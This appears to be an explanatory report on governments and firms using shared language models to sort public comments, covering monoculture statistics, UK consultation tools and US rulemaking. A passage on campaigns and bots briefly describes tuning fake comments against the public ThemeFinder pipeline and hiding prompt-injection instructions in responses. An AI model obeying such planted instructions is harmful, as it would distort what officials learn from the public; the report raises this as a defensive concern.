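# When Many Organizations Use the Same AI Model to Read Public, Employee and Customer Opinion

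## How one model comes to read opinion for many organizations

Organizational listening means collecting and interpreting what people tell an institution. Governments do it when they consult citizens on a proposal, employers when they survey their staff, and companies when they go through customers' reviews, complaints and calls. All three increasingly use large language models, AI systems that take in text and produce text in reply, to do the interpreting, and many of the products they buy run on the same few models. Individual uses seem fairly harmless, such as a council finding out what residents think of a bus lane or a retailer finding out why people return shoes. It is less clear what happens when hundreds of institutions depend on one model to sort what people have told them, or whether anyone would notice if it sorted badly.

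Most of this text used to get little attention. Macnamara (2022), in *Organizational Listening in Public Communication*, draws on a decade of research inside 60 organizations and finds that they put between 80% and 95% of their communication resources into speaking. By his definition, an organization listens only if it has systems through which decision makers can understand, consider and appropriately respond to the people who want to reach them. Scale is the main obstacle. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was receiving some 25,000 complaints a month in 2017, and large governments and companies may need to hear from millions of people. They therefore delegate the job to call centres, research teams and consultation units, which often have no systematic way of analysing free text. Without a machine to read them, many comments would realistically go unread, and anyone arguing against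 shared tools has to take that into account.

*One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, in The Brussels Times, reports that 11.8% of EU enterprises used AI to analyse written language in 2025, up 4.9 percentage points in a year. This was the most common use of AI and the fastest-growing. The figure covers all kinds of text, including contracts and invoices, so it is only an upper limit on the share of enterprises that use AI to analyse opinion.

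### From a comment to a bar on a dashboard

Suppose a town council proposes a bus lane on Mill Road and 4,000 residents answer its online consultation. One of them writes: "Good idea, the buses are hopeless. But my mother's carer parks outside twice a day and I can't see where she would go."

The web form stores this as one row in a table. The council's rented software removes the writer's name and sends the comment to a language model in a batch with others, along with instructions the software company wrote. In the first step, theme generation, the model lists the themes that recur in the answers. Here they might be unreliable buses, congestion, parking for shops and safety of cyclists. A council officer may check and edit the list. In the next step, theme mapping, the model assigns each answer to themes on the list. It puts the comment under "unreliable buses". The list has no entry for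 care at home, so the model either files the second sentence under "parking for shops" or drops it. Another label records the answer's stance, meaning whether it supports or opposes the proposal, and this one counts as support. The software then adds up the labels and draws a chart, where the comment slightly lengthens the "unreliable buses" bar but the carer isn't mentioned.

Theme generation and theme mapping together make up thematic analysis, which social researchers did by hand long before language models existed. Consult, the UK government's tool for sorting consultation responses, uses the same two steps. Leaving a theme off the list is a more serious error than mapping one person's answer wrongly, because it loses the point of everyone who raised that theme, however carefully the model then maps the answers.

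To find out how well such a tool works, evaluators compare its labels with those of human analysts. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed labels and wrongly added ones:

F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + wrongly added + missed)

Suppose the council did have a theme for carers' parking, and human analysts found it in 20 answers. The model assigns it to 16 answers, 12 of which are among the analysts' 20. The model has therefore added 4 labels wrongly and missed 8, so F1 is 24/36, or about 0.67.

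A good overall score can hide a bad score of this kind. If the analysts assigned 1,000 labels across all themes, and the model matched 950, missed 50 and wrongly added 50, the pooled F1 is 0.95. Yet the 50 misses could include all 20 labels for carers' parking. More relevant to shared tools, the scores don't show whether two councils whose systems each score 0.95 have lost the same answers or entirely different ones.

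### The layers beneath the dashboard

The council in the example bought a consultation platform without choosing the model behind it, and it may not know which model that is. The platform runs on a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced this term for large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Adapting a model can mean training it further or just giving it a written instruction. The arrangement is economically attractive because one expensive training run serves thousands of products, and an improvement to the model reaches all of them. It also creates a single point of failure, because any flaw in the model passes to everything built on it.

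Several companies usually stand between that model and the person looking at the chart. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) distinguishes the model's developer, the cloud companies that supply computing power, the hosting services through which customers gain access to models (such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure), and the downstream developers who adapt the models. End users may reach a model directly or through any of these intermediaries. So the council may rent its platform from one vendor, a hospital its staff survey from another and a shoe retailer its review analysis from a third, and all three products can still run on the same model, even if the vendors use different clouds.

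Chains like this are well documented outside opinion analysis. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships between organizations from more than 13,000 public documents. According to their dataset, ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model. Those clients then use OpenAI's models indirectly. People at the far end of such a chain often know little about what happens further up, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). *AI Supply Chains* (2025) adds that spreading development over several companies makes it less clear who is responsible for quality.

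Among the 1,204 companies with documented ties concerning AI models, the best-connected tenth hold about 85% of those ties, by Cen and colleagues' count. They counted public reports of deals and began their search from 36 large model providers, so the figure is not a market share. Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises pay for direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and much enterprise spending on AI goes to writing software, for which organizations may choose different models than they would for sorting survey answers. In finance, OpenAI was the most-used provider among both the firms (76%) and the regulators (48%) that took part in the survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

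Organizations do not all use the same model. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) found that only 27% of the largest US companies run a single primary AI platform, and that over the previous year companies added platforms far more often than they dropped them. But different platforms can run the same model. Microsoft, for example, has built OpenAI's models into its own products. It is probably the case that many organizations share a handful of models and that most don't know which others use the same one.

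### Twenty organizations and one missed concern

Kleinberg and Raghavan coined the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended it to different systems built in very similar ways. The usual worry about monoculture is correlated errors, meaning that the systems make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would if they erred independently.

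Suppose twenty organizations each receive comments that include the same minority concern, such as the carer's parking, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. The expected number that miss it is 20 × 0.1 = 2, whether or not they share a model, because expected values add even when the events are dependent.

The chances of extreme results, however, depend on whether the errors are independent. If the twenty err independently, the probability that all of them miss the concern is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. The probability that none misses it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If all twenty use one model and share its error completely, they all catch the concern or all miss it, so the probability that all miss it is 10% and the probability that none does is 90%.

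Most real arrangements will lie somewhere between. Write n for the number of organizations, p for the chance that any one of them misses the concern, and ρ (rho) for the correlation between the misses of any two, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of the number of misses, a measure of how widely that number scatters around its average, is then

n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

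Each organization contributes p(1 − p), here 0.09, to the variance, and each of its pairings with the n − 1 others adds ρ times that amount. If errors are independent, the pairings add nothing and the variance is 1.8. It rises to about 12.1 at ρ = 0.3 and to 36 at ρ = 1.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected misses | Variance | Chance that all twenty miss the concern | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
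| 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 10⁻²⁰ | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 12.1 | 3% | 36% |
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 10% | 90% |

The last two entries in the middle row rest on the assumption that the organizations share one error completely in 30% of cases and err independently in the rest. The correlation alone does not determine the probability that all of them err the same way, so other assumptions would give different figures even with the same variance.

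If the organizations' errors are independent, about 12 of every 100 minority concerns reach all twenty organizations. Each of the other 88 is missed by at least one organization, and practically none is missed by all. If the organizations all share one model, 90 concerns reach all twenty and 10 reach none. The total number of misses is 200 in both cases, so sharing a model doesn't change the average error rate but concentrates the misses on the same concerns.

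Whether the bunching is bad depends largely on how the organizations are related. A resident who raises the matter of the carer with the council, the health service and her member of parliament may need only one of them to pick it up. If all three share a blind spot, she loses her second and third chances. But when twenty unrelated employers each decide about their own canteen, staff whose employer misses a complaint wouldn't be helped if the other nineteen caught it, so the bunching does them no direct harm.

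Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because outcomes trace back to one source rather than to the interplay of many. They have hiring in mind, but the point seems to apply here too, since whoever finds the 10 lost concerns can restore them to twenty organizations with one repair. However, separate systems produce conflicting results, which is often how people discover that something has gone wrong. When twenty organizations get identical charts from one model, there is no conflict to prompt anyone to check.

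The shared model may also be better than the tools it replaces. If it misses 5% of minority concerns where the organizations' own tools missed 10%, the expected number of the twenty organizations that miss a given concern falls from 2 to 1. But the probability that all twenty miss it is then 5%, far higher than with independent tools. An official could reasonably prefer either arrangement.

Two assumptions in the arithmetic may not hold. One is that organizations sharing a model share all of its errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) assumes this in its theoretical case, where institutions use one model and their errors are perfectly correlated. But organizations give a model different texts and instructions, and may run different versions of it. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems built on a common foundation model fail the same people, and got mixed results that depended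 largely on how the model was adapted. Training only a small final layer on top of the model produced more uniform failures than retraining the model itself. Their experiments used older models and tasks other than sorting opinion, so they are a reason to measure ρ in each setting rather than assume it equals 1.

The other assumption is that different models err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly among larger models and those from the same company. If errors were independent, twenty organizations spread evenly over four models would all miss the concern only once in 10,000 cases, but with correlated errors they would probably all miss it more often.

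Two tools that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors are independent (0.9 × 0.9 for both being right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both being wrong), so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that they share flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that agreement beyond this level shrinks a great deal, and sometimes vanishes, once the analyst allows for some questions being harder than others. Every tool, and most human readers, may misread a sarcastic or badly spelled comment even if the tools have nothing in common. The person who wrote it is misread just as widely as if every organization used the same model, but buying a different model would not help.

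### Three claims that need separate evidence

Critics of shared tools tend to run three claims together, and each could be true without the others.

The claim that errors coincide is a statistical claim about ρ. Testing it requires running several tools on the same comments and comparing their results with human labels that people have reason to trust. Evidence from hiring or multiple-choice questions makes the claim more plausible for opinion analysis but cannot establish it.

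Institutions that use the same model can come to notice the same things even when the model makes no errors. If its lists of themes lean towards cost and convenience, twenty dashboards can each be accurate by their own categories and still direct twenty management teams to the same few topics. Conversely, shared errors may do little to narrow what officials notice if they read a good sample of the original comments themselves.

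The claim about regulation is that laws that sort AI systems into risk tiers, with requirements based on the danger of each particular use, cannot account for the combined effect of many systems. The table gives some support for this. An inspector who audits any one of the twenty organizations will measure a 10% miss rate in every row. The correlation appears only when organizations are compared, so records on a single system will not reveal it unless they name the underlying model and someone is responsible for comparing them with other organizations' records.

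## The UK government's two tools for reading consultation responses

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a team of engineers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is building Consult to sort free-text answers for departments across government. The Department for Transport built its own tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool, with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Both teams have published tests that compare their tool's work with people's on individual consultations.

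### How Consult sorts an answer

DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record from May 2025, is the fullest public description of the tool. It describes six tasks, and for each one the software sends a language model some text and a written instruction. The first, question expansion, adds context to the consultation question from a summary of the consultation's aims. In the second, sentiment analysis, the model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The software then groups the responses by label and sends them in batches for topic generation, in which the model lists the themes it finds in each batch. Condensation merges similar themes from different batches into one much shorter list. Refinement rewords the themes so that they don't imply a position for or against. Finally, in mapping, the model assigns each response to as many themes as apply, or to none, and gives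 a reason.

The Mill Road resident liked the bus lane but worried about where her mother's carer would park. The model would probably label her comment as agreement and list its themes in a batch with other supporters' comments, few of which are likely to mention parking. Even if that batch's list included her concern about the carer, condensation might well merge it into a general theme about parking. Officials can correct this when they review the list, but a theme still missing after that is very hard to recover.

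In May 2025 Consult used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and the Incubator accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its current model is harder to determine. The Incubator publishes the pipeline's code and prompts as a free package, *ThemeFinder*, which works with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as several open ones. The package's sample code uses GPT-4o, and so do the team's own tests, according to the Incubator for AI's *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder*. But the project page, the Incubator for AI's *Consult*, named no model in September 2026, and the 2025 evaluations give scores without naming one. An official in another department would be unable to tell from these documents whether Consult uses the same model as the complaints software her department rents.

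Consult's rollout has been slow. DSIT listed the tool as "pre-deployment" in May 2025, with a few test users. In September 2026 the Incubator was still not taking on new consultations, but it was testing Consult on a small number of live ones and planned a wider rollout in 2027. The plan to run hundreds of consultations through one pipeline has therefore not yet been carried out, so there is still time to find out what the pipeline would miss.

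### Consult's three live tests

The first live test used a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six officials divided the responses among themselves. The officials saw each response next to the themes Consult had assigned, and ticked or unticked boxes where they disagreed. They changed nothing in 60% of responses, and Consult's average F1 score was 0.76. The Incubator calculates F1 for each response and averages the scores, so a theme that appears in only a few responses has little effect on the result.

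The officials' corrections mostly involved a few themes. On one question that the evaluation describes in detail, a single theme accounted for 84 of 148 removals and another for 70 of 216 additions, which swapped the two most common themes. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places in the ranking. Makinson and colleagues consider the overall effect on rankings negligible because the average theme moved about one place.

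Consult was worse at identifying points that weren't on the list. The officials added the label "Other" to 14% of responses to show that they contained something the themes didn't cover. Consult could also use this label, but it did so 47 times, compared with 793 in the officials' final labels. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", because they judged that the person had given a reason that wasn't on the list.

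Consult wasn't responsible for all of these cases. The officials sometimes used "Other" to mark a negative comment, or because they had overlooked a theme on the list. In hindsight, they also felt that a longer list from an earlier stage of the pipeline had contained most of the missing themes, and that they should have trusted it more. So the pipeline had often found these themes before either the last round of condensing or the officials' own editing removed them.

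The second test used responses to the Independent Water Commission's review of water industry regulation in England and Wales. Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Its labels scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of expert reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. The announcement also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it has two chances to find a match. If agreement means assigning identical themes, though, the figures imply that Consult's average agreement with a single group was between 60% and 69%, still higher than the 55% between the groups.

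Water companies, regulators and charities often sent long submissions that did not follow the questionnaire. The Commission's policy experts read these one by one instead of using Consult (Independent Water Commission, 2025). That seems a sensible use of experts' time, but it means any errors by the model will mainly affect members of the public, who are less likely than a water company to notice that their point is missing.

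The third and largest test used the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. In it, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 answers. The two ended up with identical themes for 65% of the answers, and their F1 score against each other was 0.710. In the second phase, a single reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738 answers, taking a median of 19 seconds per answer. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of these answers, and Consult's F1 score was 0.816. Altogether, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so in their judgment Consult mostly erred by missing themes. The Scottish officials had also added more themes than they removed, 1,671 compared with 763.

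As in Scotland, the corrections made little difference to the ranking of themes, which moved by half a place on average. However, that average excludes any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. The Incubator for AI had a technical reason to exclude small themes, since a handful of answers can move them several places. But most questions in the second phase had between 3,000 and 5,000 answers, and on a question with 5,000 the cut-off is 250 people. Consult could have missed every mention of a concern that 200 people raised on such a question without changing this measure.

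Reviewers could also mark an answer "None of the above" if it made a point the list didn't cover. They did so for 4.5% of answers, or roughly 3,200. The Incubator takes this as reassurance that the list left out no common theme. That is probably reasonable, but the figure is weaker evidence about uncommon themes. Reviewers might not use the label for a comment like the Mill Road resident's, which makes one point on the list and one off it, because "None of the above" doesn't accurately describe an answer that fits a listed theme.

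### The Department for Transport's repeated runs

The Department for Transport's tool had processed 200,000 responses containing more than 8 million words by the time of its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). CAT follows the same two steps as Consult, with a review by officials in between. The main difference is that CAT runs each step several times. In theme generation, each run works through the responses in a different random order and produces its own list, and a further stage merges the lists. In mapping, a response gets a theme only if most runs assign it.

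The department calls this "an ensemble of LLMs", but the evaluation describes repeated calls, and the only models it names for version 1.0 are from Google's Gemini family. The runs may use more than one version of Gemini, but nothing in the evaluation suggests that they use another company's model.

A majority vote among three runs can remove errors that vary from run to run, but not errors the model makes consistently, which are also the most likely to recur in the next consultation. Suppose the model misses a theme in 10% of the responses that contain it. If chance determines which responses it misses in each run, the vote lowers the rate to 2.8% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if the model misreads the wording of the same responses every time, all three runs miss the theme in those responses and the rate stays at 10%.

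There is some evidence that many of the tool's errors are consistent across runs. The department had hoped to flag doubtful labels using the probability the model assigned to its own output, but this was close to 100% for every label in the test, including those that human reviewers judged wrong. A model that assigns such a high probability to its answer will usually repeat it when given the same text again. However, majority voting improved the tool's mapping, particularly its ranking of themes, so some errors must have varied between runs.

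The tool's margins of error don't account for consistent errors either. Officials see a confidence interval around the share of responses that mention each theme. The software calculates it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the labelled responses and treats the labels as correct, so the interval reflects only how the share might vary with a different set of respondents.

The department does try to keep minority views. As well as the main themes, the tool looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that may matter for policy. Officials in the live pilots ended up with 749 of them, 90% of which the tool had found. That percentage mostly measures how many of the tool's suggestions the officials kept, because they had little chance of noticing insights it missed. They checked the list against a random sample of responses, and the department's guidance on the size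 of that sample assumes that each theme appears in at least 5% of responses. In its worked example, officials read 120 responses out of 5,000. If the council officer on Mill Road read 120 of the 4,000 comments, a point made by 20 residents would have about a 46% chance of appearing in the sample, and a point made by three would have about a 9% chance.

### What happens when reviewers see the answer first

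In all the live tests with a known design, reviewers saw the tool's labels before making their own decisions. This is a weakness because people tend to stay close to a starting point they are given, a habit psychologists call anchoring. In a blind evaluation, human analysts work without seeing the AI's answer. The Department for Transport ran both kinds of test, and its tool did much better when people could see its output.

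| Measure | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's main themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Share of the tool's labels that people also chose (precision) | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Share of people's labels that the tool also chose (recall) | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The third row shows the biggest change. Analysts who could not see the tool's labels did not choose 29% of them, whereas reviewers who could see them rejected only 4%. This difference is consistent with anchoring, since reviewers may accept a theme they would never have thought of themselves when it is already ticked.

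Anchoring may not account for the whole gap. The live mapping test covered seven questions and 720 responses, from a consultation on booking driving tests and a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. The blind test covered eleven different questions and about 9,100 responses, and paid crowd workers had helped to code eight of those questions. The department had also upgraded the model before some of the live pilots. Both tests of theme generation used responses from a public call for ideas on national transport strategy. For that source, the tool found an average of 75% of people's themes across three questions in the blind test and 84% across 19 questions in the live pilot. This 9-point gap is smaller than the overall gap of 15 points, but the methods still differed, because another language model decided which themes matched in the blind test. To measure anchoring properly, the department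 would have to show the tool's labels to some reviewers and hide them from others checking the same responses.

In the benefits study, anchoring also affects the human baseline, because the paired reviewers whose agreement served as the standard both started from Consult's labels. When two people separately edit the same draft, their versions usually differ more from each other than either does from the draft. If each reviewer left Consult's labels unchanged in 73% of answers and chose independently which ones to change, both would leave the labels unchanged in only 53% of answers (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often made identical changes, they would therefore match Consult more often than each other. The pairs actually matched each other in 65% of answers, between those two figures.

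The Incubator concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process. That may be true, but if reviewers corrected Consult's labels in different ways, this comparison would tend to favour Consult even if the labels were mediocre. The two figures also come from different phases of the study, and experts gave further feedback on the themes between those phases.

Reviewers did not always accept Consult's output. The Incubator ran a separate test on answers to the benefits consultation that came through a campaign website. In the phase with two reviewers, Consult's F1 scores against them were only about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was 0.48. When single reviewers checked a further set, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The Incubator doesn't explain the increase. It could be due to a revised list of themes or to reviewers who were less inclined to make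 changes, and either would mean that the score depends on much more than the model.

The most useful comparisons are the few in which people coded the same responses without seeing the tool's work. Crowd workers did this for eight of the Department for Transport's questions. On all eight, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another, as measured by kappa, a score that corrects for chance agreement. The department's own researchers coded a ninth question, and their kappa was 0.77 with each other and 0.60 with the tool. This last result is weak evidence because it comes from 50 responses, but it suggests that the tools may match casual coders more easily than trained ones.

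These blind mapping scores also depend on a good list of themes, which human researchers had written. The department cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which language models both wrote the list and did the mapping, and the best model reached an F1 of only 0.45. When the list left out a theme, each response that mentioned it contained a mapping error. The department also wants officials to concentrate on checking the list, but for different reasons. It treats the share of respondents who mention a theme only as a broad proportion, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation. It also considers the tool's mapping accurate enough to make a formal check of that step optional.

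### The case for using them anyway

People are not a reliable alternative either. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers who had worked on a consultation each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and they agreed with each other on the themes only 62% of the time. They also made procedural mistakes in 29 of 1,200 cases, such as skipping a response or entering a label in the wrong place. Consult matched a supervisor's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the advisers. But it took three minutes, while the advisers took six hours, and DSIT estimates that it cost one four-hundredth as much.

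The tools also process every response. Human analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 responses for this. A human team would have roughly an even chance of missing the Mill Road resident's point at this stage. In very large consultations, officials sometimes never analyse the remaining responses. A model that processes all 4,000 comments could at least pick up the carer's comment. The Scottish officials also liked that Consult's themes came from the responses rather than from their own expectations.

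The tools also save a lot of money and time. Departments pay outside consultants up to £100,000 to analyse one consultation, and the work can take months. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, or £1.5 million to £4 million a year if it used the tool for all of them. The UK government expects Consult to save officials 75,000 days of work a year. Officials can then spend more time working out what the responses mean, and they get the results while they can still act on them.

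Neither team found that its tool served some groups much worse than others. Consult's scores in the benefits consultation were almost the same for people who reported a disability (0.819) and those who didn't (0.815). The Department for Transport found no consistent differences by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. But it tested only three questions, and its respondents came from an online panel and were probably more comfortable with written English than the general public.

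For a department with one large consultation to get through, this is a good argument even if the blind scores are the right ones to use, as long as officials put real effort into the list of themes.

### Whether the same kind of point goes missing each time

The case is less complete when one tool handles consultation after consultation. A human team that overlooks carers in a consultation on buses probably won't analyse the next ones, on benefits and water bills. Consult would use the same prompts for all three, and possibly the same model. The correlation between misses, ρ in the earlier arithmetic, could therefore be higher than a shared model alone would produce. The Department for Transport found that small changes in the wording of prompts affected its results, so sharing the wording probably matters too. The people affected also overlap. A disabled person may respond to all three consultations,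 and if the pipeline tends to drop the kind of point she makes, it could be missing from all three analyses.

The existing tests can't detect this. Each compares a tool with people on a list of themes drawn up for one set of questions, and a theme like "parking for carers" has no counterpart in a consultation about water companies. To find a pattern, someone would have to classify the missed points by kind instead of by subject, then check whether the same kinds have high miss rates across consultations. The classification could separate personal circumstances from general arguments, or conditional support from outright support. Much of the data already exists, since reviewers of the Scottish and benefits consultations recorded more than 20,000 themes that they thought Consult had missed.

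Some evidence hints that the tools' errors may follow a pattern. In both consultations the reviewers added far more themes than they removed, although the Incubator says this is because people apply labels more freely than Consult does. In Scotland the corrections clustered on particular themes, and Consult tended to record a reason that wasn't on the list as no reason. Researchers checking the transport tool noticed that it sometimes read too much into a response or mistook its sentiment. Neither team has published a count of such errors across consultations. The errors also may not recur from one consultation to the next, because the software gives the model fresh context each time and different officials edit each list.

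The government's two tools provide some variety, since one was using an OpenAI model when DSIT last named it and the other uses Google's. But a single consultation normally goes through only one tool. Processing the water responses cost £240, so running a second tool on the same text would cost very little compared with the 22 hours of expert checking. Models from different companies can give different results for the same comments, and officials could read the responses where the results differed.

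### Campaigns and bots

The comments may also be organized or fake. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) cites press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study of the UK's October 2023 consultation on vaping. The consultation received 118,756 responses, and the Department of Health and Social Care judged more than 90,000 of them (76%) to be fraudulent. Almost all of the bot responses were to multiple-choice questions and opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. After the department removed them, 79.6% of the remaining responses supported the plans. If all of the fraudulent responses opposed the plans, counting them would have reduced support to about 19%.

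The bots mostly ticked boxes, so the case doesn't show that anyone has got fake comments past a tool that sorts free text. For the written answers, the health department used topic modelling, an older statistical method, rather than a language model, and officials read a sample of quotes. But a campaigner with a language model could now produce 90,000 differently worded comments almost as easily as ticking boxes, and a search for duplicates would miss most of them. None of the six tasks in Consult's pipeline checks who wrote a response, so departments have to remove fakes before the sorting starts.

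A common pipeline would make such a campaign easier to prepare. Anyone can download *ThemeFinder*, run it on invented comments and adjust the wording until it produces the themes they want. If every department used the same pipeline, wording that worked on one consultation would probably work on others. With separate tools or human analysts, the campaigner would have to guess how each would react. Running one model repeatedly is a poor defence against text tuned to that model. A campaigner could also try prompt injection, which means putting hidden or disguised instructions to the model in a response. The Department for Transport was still testing its tool against this when it published its evaluation.

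Campaigns by real people raise a different problem, because officials have to decide how to count genuine responses that were organized together. Four campaigns supplied about 48,300 of the 50,114 responses that the Independent Water Commission received, and 1,769 arrived by other routes. If 100 of those 1,769 people had raised the same concern, it would have appeared in 5.7% of the responses outside the campaigns but only 0.2% of the full total, far below the 5% cut-off that the Incubator used in its benefits evaluation. The Commission partly avoided this dilution by reporting separately on campaign responses that didn't match its own questions, including 970 that followed a single template. But it merged the other campaign responses into its main results, and for at least one open question it listed only the top five themes, the last of which appeared in 9% of responses. Decisions like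 these affect minority views at least as much as the model does, and if many departments adopt one tool, officials may end up leaving these decisions to its default settings.

Shared tools could also help with defence, because a team that runs one pipeline for all departments is well placed to notice the same unusual phrasing in consultations on vaping, buses and benefits. The team would have to compare responses across departments, which might require new agreements because the Incubator signs a separate one with each department.

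## Four models read the same US rulemaking comments

The UK evaluations each compare one tool with people, so they don't show how much the choice of model matters. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having four models read the same comments on a US food-assistance rule. The models largely agreed on who supported the rule but agreed much less on what people had argued. This disagreement matters because US law requires an agency to answer the arguments.

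### Why sorting matters in US rulemaking

When a federal agency wants to make or repeal a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish the proposal and invite written comments from anyone. The agency must consider the comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its final rule. The comments and responses become part of the administrative record, the evidence a court examines if someone challenges the rule. The court can strike down the rule as arbitrary if, for instance, the agency ignored an important objection. *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026) therefore advises opponents of deregulation to write comments that will support later lawsuits.

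The number of people on each side matters less in US rulemaking than it might in a local consultation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells the public that commenting is "not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters. Suppose a shop owner explains that a rule would leave her with spoiled lettuce, and the software files this under "cost to business". The officials who draft the response may answer the general complaint about cost without checking the claim about spoilage. Her comment stays in the record, where a litigant could find it, but it may not have influenced the rule.

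Sorting comments involved choices like this long before language models. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. EPA's proposal to revoke its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health alone drew more than 300,000 comments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Comment Deluge Shows Opposition to Nixing Endangerment Finding* (2025).

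### Which agencies use language models, and with what safeguards

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran an early pilot on public comments about a proposed rule for Head Start, a preschool programme for low-income families. HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes a language model that tagged the comments by topic, sentiment and intent and drafted a summary for each topic. Policy experts chose most of the topics, and Head Start staff reviewed the comments and reworked the summaries. The pilot ended in February 2024.

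Other agencies have since adopted similar tools. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built one that labels each comment's stance. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* explains that a classifier trained on one rule may not transfer to the next, but a general model can. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the CDC was using its tool in August 2026. Lee adds that the Department of Transportation uses agentic AI, in which a model completes a series of steps on its own, to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

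The main safeguard is human review, but its extent varies. HHS staff manually review every comment after one of the department's tools groups them by theme. EPA allows AI, under human supervision, to pick out substantive comments, separate their arguments and sort the arguments by theme. Its October 2025 public guidance says that people draft the responses. Yet EPA's inventory of AI uses includes a pilot in one regional office that summarizes comments and drafts responses, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). EPA does not class the pilot as high-impact because its output is not the "principal basis" for decisions.

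That classification affects what outsiders can learn. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions for these inventories, agencies report on testing and monitoring only for high-impact uses that they have fully deployed. They name any vendor, but there is no field for the underlying model, so the inventories can't show how many agencies sort comments with the same one.

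Human reviewers also can't notice what a model missed if they see only the passages it extracted. PNNL, a US national laboratory, tested a model that extracts relevant passages from letters, using 250 letters about two federal proposals. About 78% of what the model extracted matched the experts' selections, but it found only about 20% of what the experts had selected. Part of the gap arose because the experts tended to mark more text, and the test left out the expert feedback that the full system relies on.

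Courts haven't settled how much human reading the law requires. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* says there are reasonable but untested arguments that an agency can't meet its duties by rubber-stamping a model's output. Skerry's *Don’t Believe the Hype* (2026) suggests that an agency may have to explain to a court how its staff prompted the tool and checked the results. Skerry's organization, Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but wants agencies that do use it to disclose which AI they used, when and how. Even basic information like this can be hard to get. Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025) asks a federal court to make the Education Department release records on whether it uses AI to analyse comments.

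### The experiment

Najera and colleagues gave four models the same 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP, the country's main food-assistance benefit. At the time, the rule affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million recipients. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium, from the French company Mistral.

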